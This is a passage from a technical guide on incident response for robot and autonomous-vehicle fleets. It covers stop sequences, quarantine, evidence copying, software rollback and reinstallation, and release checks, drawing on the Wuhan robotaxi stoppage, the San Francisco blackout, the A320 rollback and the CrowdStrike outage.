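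The messages that passengers received don't establish the cause of the stoppage. An automated announcement in the car on the ring road mentioned a "network issue", but another passenger's screen showed a fault in the driving system, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither Baidu nor the government had published the cause by late July. FintecDaily still found no explanation from Baidu in early September.

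The cause matters to other operators because the remedies differ. If the cars lost contact and stopped as designed, their designers chose the wrong minimal risk condition for a ring road. If the driving software crashed, a better plan for pulling over might not have helped, because the cars would have needed that software to carry it out.

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April. Later that month Chinese regulators stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles nationwide, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, as reported in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The freeze kept every robotaxi company from adding cars, starting test projects or expanding to new cities, although Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide could continue their existing services. Regulators finished an industry-wide safety review in late June, and some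 cities had begun issuing permits again by 23 July.

Apollo Go cars reappeared on Wuhan's streets in early July, some with safety drivers. On 3 August, 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that passengers could book them in three districts. FintecDaily described the districts as outlying areas with simpler traffic, and found that some users in one of them waited a long time without getting a car. If the example fleet had stood still from 1 April to 3 August, it would have lost service worth nearly $50 million.

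China has also drafted a mandatory standard that would require driverless cars to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance with their onboard systems. Phoenix reported that the drafters had finished the version for approval on 16 June. Since 18 August, Baidu's terms of service have listed network failures and hacking among the known risks that a passenger accepts by ordering a ride, according to FintecDaily.

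### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco for a different reason three months before the Wuhan stoppage. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited in the road.

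During San Francisco's December power outage, just over 800 Waymo cars entered the blackout area and stopped a total of 1,593 times, according to Waymo figures reported by The Voice of San Francisco. Wang (2026) reported from a March city hearing that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes (*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

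A rough calculation shows how a procedure that works in a small blackout can lead to a backlog like this in a large one. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. If each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 a minute. Suppose all 800 cars were in the area at once and each reached a dark signal every two minutes. If the cars asked for help at one signal in ten, they would send about 40 requests a minute and rarely wait. If they asked at every signal, they would wait nearly four minutes for every two minutes of driving, and Waymo would need at least 160 assistants to prevent a backlog.

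In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote staff. William Riggs, an engineering professor, argued in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) that the cars should be free to proceed without checking with remote staff. Waymo mostly took the second approach. It can now alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, so cars don't need to check with staff at traffic lights that have lost power. This works for any number of cars, but it removes a human check at junctions that are more dangerous than usual.

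Unlike the cars in Wuhan, Waymo's cars could still receive commands from the central service. After city officials asked people to stay off the streets, Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves. Mass Transit reports that Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. but the mayor apparently didn't learn of this until about 8:24. Emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo has since promised a line that stays open during large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

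An operator that expects a problem should stop some units early. Waymo tracked the storm that flooded San Francisco Bay Area streets on 18 November 2026 and reduced the number of cars on the road, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). It paused service only after cars had stalled on flooded streets, but the two reported stalls were a much smaller problem than the blackout had been.

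### A stop sequence

Both cases suggest that a fleet needs a planned sequence of steps for stopping:

1. Stop giving new tasks to any unit.
2. Let each unit finish its current task, or hand the task to a person.
3. Send the unit to a safe place.
4. Hold it there until someone with the restart key releases it.
5. Confirm through a second channel that it has stopped.
6. Send people to every unit that is silent or still moving.

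The second and third steps give a faulty robot more time to do harm. In the example stop order, each of the 980 robots has a 10% chance of being affected. If an affected robot does $10,000 of expected harm a day, ten minutes of finishing tasks and driving to parking places adds about $7,000 of expected harm in total. For warehouse robots behind a fence, the operator might as well skip both steps and let them halt in the aisles. A hospital robot that halts in a lift or a fire door can delay a patient's treatment or an evacuation, so it should usually continue to a safe place unless the fault affects its movement.

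Each robot should store a map of safe places in its own memory so that it can still find somewhere to park when the central service fails.

The second channel is necessary because a compromised robot can report that it has stopped when it hasn't. If 1% of the reports are wrong, about ten of the 980 robots are still running. The second report can come from a site camera, the door sensors or a person walking down the aisle, as long as it doesn't pass through the robot's own software. Suppose that by 09:50, ten minutes after the order, staff have confirmed through both channels that 940 robots have stopped. If 20 people each need five minutes per robot, they can reach the other 40 by 10:00.

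All the robots should stop taking new tasks at the same moment, but their trips to the parking area may need to be staggered. Suppose the 800 warehouse robots work at ten sites, 80 at each, and a site's parking area can take in one robot every 15 seconds. The last robot will park after 20 minutes however the operator schedules the trips. But if all 80 set off at once, most will queue at the entrance and may block an emergency exit. If 20 set off every five minutes, the others can wait out of the way. Robots near patients or exits should go first.

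### Units that are offline or keep moving

A robot that has lost its network connection can't receive a stop command, so the usual solution is a timer. The central service regularly sends each robot a signed permission to work, and a robot that hasn't received one for a set time drives to its safe place and stays there. It should stop where it is only if it can't reach the safe place, since stopping in the lane caused the trouble in Wuhan.

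A short timer limits how long a faulty robot can run, but it also stops the whole fleet during brief network failures. Suppose the network fails for more than one minute about once a week and for more than ten minutes about once a year, and each false stop costs half an hour of service, or $8,300. False stops would then cost about $430,000 a year with a one-minute timer and $8,300 with a ten-minute timer. But each time the network is down when all 1,000 robots have a dangerous fault, the longer timer adds about $62,500 of expected harm. The ten-minute timer is therefore better unless this happens at least about seven times a year. The 20 attending robots shouldn't have a timer that stops them. An alarm should call a carer instead.

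A robot that is online but ignores the command is more worrying. Staff should keep people away from it, send the command again through another route and, if it is safe to get close, press the button on the machine. If they can't approach the robot, they should close doors to contain it, keep it off its charger and let its battery run down. The battery may last six hours, so someone has to stay and guard the area.

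Technicians should start by examining the robots that don't respond to the stop command within ten minutes. Suppose 1% of healthy robots and half of infected ones fail to respond in that time. If a robot had a 10% chance of being infected before the command, that chance rises to about 85% when it doesn't respond.

### Infection without the internet

Robots that have stopped moving can still infect one another. Cutting the internet connection would have kept outsiders from controlling Unitree's Go1 through the cloud, but it wouldn't stop an infection from spreading over Bluetooth among robots of the four models with the 2025 flaw.

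An implant could block new firmware, as Makris warned, so a remote repair isn't enough. An operator should keep a suspect robot disconnected from other robots and the central service until technicians have checked it.

Unitree announced in late September 2025 that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. An operator should ask Unitree which software version contains the fix for each model and then confirm that every robot has it.

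Quarantine has to cover every radio on the robot, which may include Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, a mobile connection and a link to a handheld controller. A "radio off" setting in software isn't reliable, because an intruder who controls the operating system can make the radio appear off while it is still on. Using a physical switch or removing the radio module is more reliable. The mobile network company can suspend all the fleet's SIM cards remotely, which helps if the robots are spread over many sites. For a few suspect robots, technicians can use a shielded room or a metal enclosure that they have tested with a phone.

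Parking robots out of each other's radio range works badly for a large fleet. Bluetooth often reaches about 10 metres indoors, and stronger radios reach much further. Parking 1,000 robots 10 metres apart would take about 100,000 square metres, or 14 football pitches.

The stop sequence can spread an infection, because it parks robots next to one another. If ten infected warehouse robots are spread at random across the ten sites, six or seven of the sites will probably have at least one. Parking each site's robots together would then expose more than 500 robots to infection. If the operator suspects an infection that spreads by radio, the robots should stay where they are, or in the small groups they already work in, until someone has switched off their radios.

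An infection could also spread through charging docks, because many contain a computer and a network connection, and robots take turns using them. A quarantined robot still needs power, because some evidence disappears when its battery dies, so technicians should use a charger that carries no data. They should also avoid plugging the same laptop or memory stick into one robot after another.

Shared credentials can let an intruder back in after technicians have cleaned the robots. If every robot uses the same Wi-Fi password or access key, an intruder who copies it from one robot has a credential that works for the whole fleet, and the operator has to replace it on all 1,000 robots. If each robot has its own key, the central service can block one robot without affecting the rest. New credentials should go only to robots that have passed their checks, since the intruder would get them from any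 robot that is still infected.

### When to cut the links

Cutting a robot's links stops an infection from spreading through them, but it also ends monitoring and remote repair. It can also cause a stoppage like the one in Wuhan if moving machines halt where they are when they lose contact. The operator should therefore usually stop the robots and confirm that they have stopped before disconnecting them.

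How long the operator can wait before cutting the network links depends on how fast the infection spreads. If each infected robot infects another every two days, ten infected robots will infect about 0.1 more on average in half an hour, at an expected cost of about $2,500, so waiting that long for an orderly stop is clearly worthwhile. If the number of infected robots doubles every ten minutes, ten become 80 in half an hour, and the operator should cut the links at once and send people to deal with the robots that halt in bad places. It should do the same if an intruder is giving dangerous commands.

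The operator can keep some monitoring by moving the robots to a quarantine network, where each one can send data to a single isolated computer but can't reach other robots, the internet or the central service. The only command that computer should send is to stop. The robots may be sending false data, so nobody should use it to clear a robot. Robots that can spread an infection by Bluetooth still need their radios switched off, so they would have to send their data by cable.

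### What to copy before wiping anything

Wiping an infected robot immediately may remove the infection, but it also destroys evidence of when the robot was infected. The operator needs that date to choose a backup from before the intrusion. The evidence may also show how the intruder got in, and if the operator doesn't find out, the cleaned robots could soon be infected again.

Responders should copy the central service's logs first, including records of logins, commands, software releases and use of the signing key. One copy covers the whole fleet, an intruder with access could delete the logs, and many systems erase old logs automatically. Someone should turn off automatic deletion within minutes of the stop order.

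A specialist should next copy the working memory of a few suspect robots, which may hold the intruder's running programs and open connections. This memory is lost when the power goes off, so these robots should stay on inside a shielded room until it has been copied. Any humanoid among them should sit or hang from a frame in the meantime. The rest of the fleet can be switched off.

Technicians should then copy the event logs from every robot and the full storage of about 40. These would be the ten or so that misbehaved or ignored the stop command, plus 30 chosen at random from the others. If 10% of the fleet is infected, a random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one infected robot. Copying 500 gigabytes from each robot takes about 42 minutes at 200 megabytes a second, so ten copying stations could handle all 40 in about three hours.

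A random sample of robots may reveal an infection but still be too small to show when it began. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 robots are infected and the sample includes three of them. On average, about 24 of the other infected robots will have caught the infection before the earliest of those three. An operator that dated the intrusion from the sample alone could easily restore a backup that was already infected. Logs from the whole fleet give the operator a much better chance of finding the first infected robot.

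Copying those logs is worth the delay. At five minutes per robot, 25 technicians would need three hours and 20 minutes, and keeping the fleet stopped for that long costs about $56,000. Repeating the ten-day reinstallation because the infection came back would cost $2.2 million. Copying the logs therefore pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a repeat by at least 2.5 percentage points.

Where possible, technicians should copy the robot's storage by connecting it directly to a separate computer, because an infected operating system can hide or alter files during copying. They should record a hash of each copy so they can later show that nobody has changed it. Recordings from hospital and attending robots may show patients, so technicians should encrypt the copies and let only a few people open them.

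The 20 attending robots can go through the same process without delaying anyone's care. Technicians copy each robot's logs after its replacement takes over and before they wipe the original, which adds about five minutes to the two-hour job.

The operator should also keep about five infected robots untouched until the investigation ends. This costs $2,000 a day in lost service, but investigators often think of new questions after seeing the first results, and a copy of a robot's data may not cover the chip or memory area they then need to examine.

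## Rolling back or reinstalling the software

Once technicians have copied the evidence, the operator can restore the software. The right method depends on what went wrong. Returning to last month's version can fix a bad update within minutes, but it won't remove an intruder who broke in two months ago.

### Four remedies

A patch changes only the defective part of the software. A rollback restores an earlier version. A full reinstall erases the software and writes a trusted image in its place. Hardware replacement swaps out a whole component, such as the main computer.

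| Remedy | Speed | What it removes | What it can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Minutes to install, but often days or weeks to write and test | One known defect | An intruder, and damage to the unit state |
| Rollback | Minutes to hours, because the software already exists | Faults that arrived with the newer version | An intruder, and flaws that the newer version had fixed |
| Full reinstall | An hour or two per unit by hand | Everything in the storage it overwrites | Malicious code in component firmware or in restored unit state |
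| Hardware replacement | Hours to months, depending on spares | Everything in the old component | Infections in other components, and any defect in the image that the new one runs |

A rollback suits a bad update because the operator doesn't have to understand the fault and needs only good evidence that the older version doesn't have it. Suppose the example fleet has three failures in its first two days on a new version. At that rate, the old version would have had about 45 failures in the previous 30 days. If it had none, rolling back is the safer choice.

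An intruder can survive a rollback, or even a reinstall, by hiding in storage that neither overwrites. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists the parts of an ordinary computer that run their own firmware, including the network card, graphics processor, storage drive and even some power supplies and fans. In a robot, the motor drivers, cameras and battery controller run firmware too. Reinstalling the software on the main drive doesn't change the firmware in any of these parts, and an attacker can use compromised firmware in one of them to infect the clean software again.

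Malicious code can also survive in the unit state or its backups, perhaps as an extra user account or a start-up command in a settings file.

### The A320 rollback

Airlines carried out one of the largest safety rollbacks on record over a weekend in November 2025, after an Airbus A320 briefly pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots. The European aviation regulator's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (EASA, 2026) describes a limited loss of altitude and an otherwise uneventful flight. Rutair (2025), a less authoritative source, reported that the aircraft belonged to JetBlue and that at least 15 people were hurt.

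On Friday 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), a notice to airlines, traced the weakness to the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers, which move control surfaces on the tail and wings. The computers were vulnerable only if they had type B hardware and ran software version L104, not an earlier version. In the worst case, a computer could move the elevators far enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

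EASA ordered airlines to return affected aircraft to the previous software version, L103+, before their next flight after 29 November. It allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a maintenance base. EASA still described the computer's malfunction as only a possible contributing factor in the original incident, but waiting for proof would have meant carrying passengers on aircraft running the suspect version when a safe one was available.

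Airbus estimated three hours of labour per aircraft. A mechanic checked the part numbers of both computers, loaded L103+ into one, confirmed that its part number had changed, and then did the same with the other. According to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025), the software change took a few hours at most and could fit between flights, but older aircraft needed new hardware.

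If an aircraft or its computers couldn't accept software on the spot, mechanics replaced both computers with two of the same type that already had L103+. Calling these "new hardware" is slightly misleading, because the swap was still a software rollback. However, its speed depended on the supply of spare computers. An operator whose robots accept certain firmware only at the factory would also depend on its supply of spares.

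The published counts of affected aircraft seem to conflict, mostly because they measure different things. Airbus (2025) counted about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft worldwide and said on 1 December that fewer than 100 still needed the work. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) counts 2,007 in the United States, but only about 550 of those might have needed new software or computers. The directive covered the rest because it also banned airlines from converting aircraft to the affected configuration.

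Rutair reported that about 900 older aircraft needed replacement computers. Fewer than 100 were left by Monday, so if that figure was right, airlines must have already replaced the computers in more than 800. More likely, 900 was an early estimate that turned out too high. Reports also differed on whether the A320 was grounded. Regulators had grounded the affected aircraft until mechanics did the work, but the others kept flying.

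At three hours each, 6,000 aircraft needed about 18,000 hours of labour, or 750 mechanics working eight hours a day for three days. Airlines already had those mechanics at their bases. The example fleet needs only 2,000 hours, but its 25 technicians take ten days to do the work.

Airbus had introduced L104 to support a package of safety improvements, so rolling back meant losing whatever L104 contributed to them. EASA's replacement directive of July 2026 also required airlines to amend their flight manuals, and allowed them to install later computers instead of L103+. A robot operator should likewise check that staff instructions match the restored version, and treat the rollback as temporary.

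The comparison with robots holds for a bad update but not for an intrusion, because nobody had tampered with the aircraft and mechanics could trust the part number that each computer reported.

### Why CrowdStrike's correction couldn't reach crashed computers

The Windows computers that CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed on 19 July 2024 were much harder to restore. The company's security program compares activity on a computer with rules the company sends over the internet. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a version released that February introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

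Nobody noticed the missing value for five months because the tests and the first rules accepted anything in the 21st field. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value there. The program looked for the 21st value, read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that hadn't yet received it but did little for those that had already crashed. Part of the program loads early in start-up so that it can catch malicious software, and on many computers it crashed Windows again before they could download the correction. Staff had to start each of these computers in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they often also needed a recovery key.

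By 29 July, ten days later, the number of the company's Windows installations online was about 99% of what it had been the week before the update. That count includes computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers that staff had repaired could be lower. If one installation in ten had crashed, up to a tenth of those could still have been offline. It's also possible that none were, since CrowdStrike says the number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

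Rolling back the file left the original defect in place, so CrowdStrike also patched the program. It added the missing check to the code on 25 July and planned to make the fix available for all affected versions by 9 August. Returning the program to its June version would not have removed the defect, which dated from February.

CrowdStrike submitted each release of the program to Microsoft's certification tests, but it could send out the rule file later without testing it this way because the file was configuration data. Robots also receive configuration data from the central service, including maps, speed limits and task settings. A bad value in any of these can stop a whole fleet, so the operator needs to be able to roll them back too.

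### Updating with two storage slots

A unit that crashes at start-up can repair itself if it has a second copy of its software. Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* describes a common design, in which the device has two storage areas called slots. It runs from one and leaves the other alone until the next update. On a robot, the process would go like this:

1. The robot runs from slot A and writes the new image to slot B.
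2. It checks the image's hash and the manufacturer's signature.
3. It marks slot B as the one to try next and restarts, preferably while parked on its charger.
4. The boot loader, a small program that starts the operating system, checks slot B and starts it.
5. The new software tests itself.
6. If the tests succeed, the robot marks slot B as good and keeps using it. If slot B repeatedly fails to start, the boot loader marks it as unusable and returns to slot A.

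AICP's *update_verifier*, a copy of part of Android's source code, marks a slot as good after confirming that its files aren't corrupted. A robot needs a stricter test because uncorrupted files can still contain bad control software. Before marking the slot as good, the robot could test that it can move each joint, read each sensor and stop on command.

The main drawback is the extra storage required. According to U-Boot's *Android A/B updates*, which documents the same scheme in a boot loader for small computers, every part that needs updating must have at least two copies. A robot with a 20-gigabyte image, much of it an AI model, needs 40 gigabytes for two copies.

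The fallback can also happen without anyone noticing. According to Android's documentation, manufacturers can notify users that a device has returned to its old version, but Google's own update program typically doesn't notify them. If 2% of the example fleet reverts after an urgent security update, 20 robots will still have the flaw. Each robot should therefore report its software version after every restart.

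A second slot might not have kept the CrowdStrike computers running, because both slots would crash if they read the same faulty rule file from shared storage. A robot should keep a separate copy of essential settings with each slot, or be able to start without any files from the central service. After an intrusion, technicians have to erase both slots, or a later fallback could restart the infected copy.

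### When a robot refuses the old version

Anti-rollback protection makes a unit refuse software below a certain version number. Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* describes an attack this prevents, in which an intruder with temporary control of a device installs an old version with a known flaw and restarts the device. The intruder then uses the flaw to install something permanent, which can also block future updates.

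To prevent this, the device keeps a minimum number in storage that reveals tampering. Google's documentation for Android states the rule as

image number ≥ stored number

The images in the two slots can have different numbers. If slot A holds image 42, slot B holds image 43 and the stored number is 42, the device can start from either. Once the stored number rises to 43, the device can no longer fall back to slot A. The operator should therefore wait until the new version has run reliably before raising the number, unless attackers are already exploiting the old version.

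This protection can block a rollback in an emergency. Suppose version 43 makes robots drop what they are carrying, version 42 doesn't, and every robot has already raised its stored number to 43. The robots will then reject version 42, even though it would fix the problem.

The usual solution is to take the code from version 42, number it 44, sign it again and release it as an update. The robots accept it because 44 is higher than 43. The old code brings back any security flaws that version 43 fixed, so engineers should add those fixes if they can do it quickly. Otherwise, the operator can keep the robots off outside networks until a version with the fixes is ready.

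Signing takes time if the manufacturer keeps its keys offline, as it should. If two people need six hours to fetch the keys and sign the image, the delay costs $100,000 in lost service from the example fleet. To prepare, the manufacturer could sign a renumbered copy of the old version with every release and lock it away. But anyone who stole that copy could use it to install the old version despite the robots' anti-rollback protection.

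NIST's guidelines also allow someone standing at the machine to authorise an older version. At five minutes per robot, this would take a little over three hours, as long as copying the fleet's logs. If the method depends on a physical button, remote intruders can't use it, although a dishonest technician can.

### Recovering the firmware

NIST drafted its firmware guidelines in 2017, organising them around protection, detection and recovery, and released the final version in May 2018.

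Protection means that a component accepts new firmware only if it has a valid signature or comes from an authorised person who is physically present. Detection means checking the firmware before it runs, starting from the root of trust. Recovery means getting a clean copy from protected storage or a server and checking its signature before installing it. An attack on the running firmware must not be able to destroy the means of recovery.

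Some data-centre servers already check their firmware at start-up and replace it from a protected master copy if it fails, as Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow’s Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* describes.

A small motor controller may be unable to do all this by itself. NIST allows another component, such as the robot's main computer, to check and restore its firmware. The main computer then needs the same protections, since an intruder who controls it could reinstall malicious firmware in every joint.

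Permanent memory protects a root of trust well, but nobody can correct a mistake in it. If the flaw is there, the operator has to replace the hardware or block attackers' access to the flaw another way. Replacement is also the safest choice when the operator cannot verify that a component's firmware is clean. At a hypothetical price of $1,500 each, new main computers for all 1,000 robots would cost $1.5 million before labour, so the operator needs to know which components are in doubt.

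### If the update server is compromised

An intruder in the update system can use the repair to attack the robots again. Uptane, an open standard for updating vehicle software, limits this risk by dividing the work between two servers. The image repository stores the software and signed records of each file's hash and size. The director repository keeps an inventory of vehicles and specifies what each one should install.

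The director has to sign instructions on demand, so its keys are more exposed than the keys for the image records, which the manufacturer can keep offline. A vehicle's main computer checks both servers' records before it installs anything, so an intruder who takes over only the director can't make the vehicle accept malicious software. Release numbers like those above also keep the intruder from choosing an old version.

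The intruder could still withhold updates or send genuine images that don't work together, such as new control software with old motor firmware. An intruder who gains control of both servers and their keys can defeat the design.

Uptane lets small components with limited computing power check only the director's signature, which gives them less protection. Uptane's deployment guide warns that someone who steals the director's key could make these components install malicious software. The components also have no fully secure way to replace a stolen key. After a break-in at the director, technicians should therefore inspect these components or reinstall their software directly.

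The guide recommends keeping offline copies of the vehicle inventory and of every file in the image repository, along with each file's hash. Administrators can compare the servers with these copies to find changes and then rebuild the servers. Without the inventory, they might have clean software but no reliable record of which version each robot should run.

Uptane doesn't guarantee that all of a vehicle's components update together. If each robot has 12 components and each component's update has a 99.5% chance of success, about 58 of the 1,000 robots would end up with a mixture of versions. One solution is for every component to load its new image into spare storage and confirm that it is ready. The components switch to the new images only when all have confirmed, and all return to the old ones if any fails.

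### Building the trusted image

Uptane also doesn't protect against malicious code that gets into software before the manufacturer signs it. After an intrusion, engineers can't simply reinstall the latest signed image, because the intruder may have reached the computers that produced it. They should rebuild the image in these steps:

1. Start with source code from before the intrusion and compare it with an offline copy.
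2. Build the software on a newly installed computer that has never been on the affected network.
3. Ask a second team to build it separately, then compare the hashes.
4. Add the component firmware and any AI model, and confirm their hashes with each supplier by phone or another separate channel.
5. Test the complete image against the fault that stopped the fleet.
6. Sign it and store a copy offline.

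Matching hashes in the third step make it unlikely that one compromised computer has altered the software. They don't rule out malicious source code, since both teams would build the same code. Some software includes the build time or other details that change with each build, so engineers have to remove these details before comparing the hashes.

An AI model is harder to rebuild because retraining it may take weeks and give a slightly different result. If the intruder could have altered the fleet's recordings, the operator should go back to an earlier version of the model that was not trained on them.

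If a thief may have the signing key, the manufacturer has to replace it and make the robots reject the old one. An update signed with the old key can deliver the new key, but the thief could send a competing update in the same way. Using a separate key, held offline for authorising key changes, avoids this problem. If the robots aren't set up to accept such a key, technicians have to install the new signing key by hand.

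### Choosing the restore point

The restore point is the date of the version or backup that the operator restores. After a bad update, it is usually just before the update, provided that the older version doesn't have the same defect. After an intrusion, the operator can rebuild the image but may need an old backup to restore the unit state.

Restoring an older backup lowers the chance of bringing back the infection but loses more legitimate changes. Suppose the earliest sign of an intruder dates from six days before the shutdown, but investigators suspect an earlier break-in. Each extra week they go back would cost $20,000 in repeated work on maps and settings, while restoring an infected backup would mean repeating the ten-day reinstallation for $2.2 million.

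| Age of backup | Chance that it is infected | Expected cost of a repeat | Cost of repeated work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 30% | $660,000 | $20,000 | $680,000 |
| 2 weeks | 10% | $220,000 | $40,000 | $260,000 |
| 3 weeks | 3% | $66,000 | $60,000 | $126,000 |
| 4 weeks | 1% | $22,000 | $80,000 | $102,000 |
| 5 weeks | 0.5% | $11,000 | $100,000 | $111,000 |

The four-week backup is the best choice here, even though the one-week backup predates every known sign of the intruder. The probabilities are guesses, but the operator can test the result by doubling them. The four-week backup would then cost $124,000 and the five-week backup $122,000, so the choice between those two hardly matters. An operator that keeps only two weeks of backups would pay at least twice as much.

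### What to do with the unit state

Restoring everything from one backup is convenient, but different parts of the unit state need different treatment.

| Part of the unit state | Usual treatment after an intrusion |
|---|---|
| Keys and passwords | Create new ones |
| User accounts and settings | Re-create from an approved list |
| Calibration | Keep only if a new measurement agrees with it, otherwise calibrate again |
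| Maps | Replace with a checked copy, or survey the site again |
| Logs | Copy for investigators, then erase |
| Learned behaviour and memory | Restore from before the intrusion, or discard |

If the cause was a bad update and not an intruder, the operator can usually keep the keys and most of the rest, but it should discard anything the faulty software wrote or learned.

NIST's guidelines recommend keeping known-good backups of important settings and protecting them at least as well as the originals. They also recommend a way to return to factory defaults in case the backups are bad. A device may treat its settings as good if it restarts successfully with them. That test is too weak for a robot, which can start normally with the wrong map or a dangerous lifting limit.

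Automatic checks can miss small errors. A robot can reject a camera correction of 90 degrees as impossible, but it may accept 1.5 degrees when the right value is 0.5. A technician can find the error by pointing the robot's camera at a printed target in a known position.

Factory defaults often don't work for calibration, because the correct values differ from machine to machine. NIST gives a comparable example from computing, the list of faulty sectors specific to each hard drive. Even a robot's own factory calibration may be wrong if someone has since replaced a camera or a joint. The operator should record each calibration with the serial numbers of the parts it applies to, which also guards against mix-ups like the one in Philips' reworked breathing machines.

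After a rollback, the older software may be unable to read files that the newer version has converted. NIST says that updated code should handle old settings, convert them or return to defaults. The operator should check that the older software can do the same with newer settings, and save a copy of the unit state before every update.

Learned behaviour is the hardest part to check, because an engineer often can't tell what a robot will do by inspecting its memory. Suppose a warehouse robot with an empty memory works at half speed for two days while it relearns its site. Discarding the memories of all 800 robots would then cost $320,000. This is worthwhile if keeping them carries more than about a 15% risk of repeating the $2.2 million reinstallation. Restoring memories from the four-week-old backup may be a good compromise, since a robot that has lost only a month of experience should have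 less to relearn.

### Reinstalling remotely or by hand

Remote reinstallation could eliminate most of the manual labour for the example fleet. If it fails on 2% of the 1,000 robots, technicians have to visit 20 of them. At four hours a visit, that takes 80 technician-hours, compared with 2,000 for doing every robot by hand. The 25 technicians could finish the visits in half a day.

The 2,000 hours also include checking each robot, so the real saving is smaller. If every remotely reinstalled robot still needs half an hour of hands-on checks, the total rises to about 580 hours, or three days of work. Remote reinstallation would still take fewer hours unless at least about 38% of the robots failed.

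A new image may also fail on every robot at once. If it can't start on the warehouse robots, technicians may have to visit all 800, which would take 3,200 hours of work over 16 days. The operator should therefore try each image on a few robots first.

The network can also be a bottleneck. Sending a 20-gigabyte image to 80 robots at one site takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A local server can download the image once and distribute it to the robots. The robots can check the signature themselves, so the server doesn't have to be trusted with the signing key.

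These savings are safe after an ordinary software fault. After an intrusion, the suspect software can't be trusted to replace itself and may falsely report success. If 100 infected robots went back to work because of such reports, the expected harm would be $1 million a day, more than twice the cost of keeping the entire fleet stopped.

A root of trust beneath the operating system can keep an infected system from interfering with the reinstallation, provided the root of trust controls the whole process. When the robot restarts, code that the intruder couldn't change runs first. That code checks and starts a small recovery program, which downloads the trusted image, verifies its signature and erases the old software. The infected operating system never runs during the reinstallation.

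The operating system also mustn't be able to block the restart. A separate hardware timer can force the robot into recovery unless the timer regularly receives a signed message from the operator. On the attending robots, a carer should start recovery instead.

An operator with a mixed fleet can use both methods. Suppose the 800 warehouse robots have a suitable root of trust and the other 200 robots don't. Reinstalling the software remotely on the warehouse robots would require 16 visits, which would take 64 hours, and their half-hour checks would add about 390 hours. Reinstalling it by hand on the other 200 would take 400 hours. The total is about 860 hours, so the job would take a little over four days instead of ten.

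## Checking each unit before release

A robot with clean software may still be unfit for work. It may have a cracked joint or a camera bracket that bent when it stopped, or a technician may have given it another robot's settings. The operator therefore has to check each robot before it leaves quarantine, starting with the four vetting questions about identity, software, state and behaviour. The operator also has to check the robot's physical condition separately.

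### The release checklist

For each check, the operator should set a pass mark in advance, name a tester and decide what to record. The entries below use invented limits for a warehouse robot in the example fleet. The attestation server is an isolated computer that queries each robot about its software.

| Check | Pass mark | Tester | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The robot proves that it holds its own hardware key, and the serial numbers of its main parts match its file | Attestation server, then a technician | Key identifier and serial numbers |
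| Software | Firmware, operating system, control software and AI model all match the approved list | Attestation server | The robot's signed reply and the version of the list |
| Unit state | No unknown accounts or old passwords, an approved map, and a camera within 0.1 degrees of a printed target | Technician | The measured angle and the list of accounts |
| Physical condition | No loose or damaged parts, full movement in every joint, brakes that hold the rated load and a working stop button | Mechanic | Measurements and photographs |
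| Behaviour | At least 45 correct picks out of 50, and a stop for a dummy in its path in all of 20 trials | Someone who did not repair the robot | Video and the robot's log |

Drone operators already do similar checks before each flight. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) lists a mechanical inspection of the airframe, a review of the settings, tests of the control surfaces and radio links, and calibration of sensors such as the barometer and GPS. Operators check the airframe, software and sensors again after landing.

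Testers should record measured values, not just whether each robot passed. If 40 robots in a row pass with cameras off by 0.09 degrees, the most likely explanation is that somebody hung the target crooked. If a log is missing or a reply never arrives, the tester should record the result as unknown and keep the robot in quarantine.

The pass mark of 45 picks is based on the normal error rate. A healthy robot that gets 96% of picks right will fail about 1% of the time, while one that gets only 80% right will fail about 95% of the time. The test is much worse at detecting a slight decline, since a robot that gets 90% right will pass about six times in ten. Catching 95% of those robots would take roughly 250 picks, or 83 minutes instead of 17 at 20 seconds a pick.

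### Remote attestation step by step

In remote attestation, the root of trust reports which software is installed, because an intruder may control the operating system. Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2025), in *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems*, describe four steps:

1. The verifier, here the attestation server, sends the robot a challenge, which is a number it has never used before.
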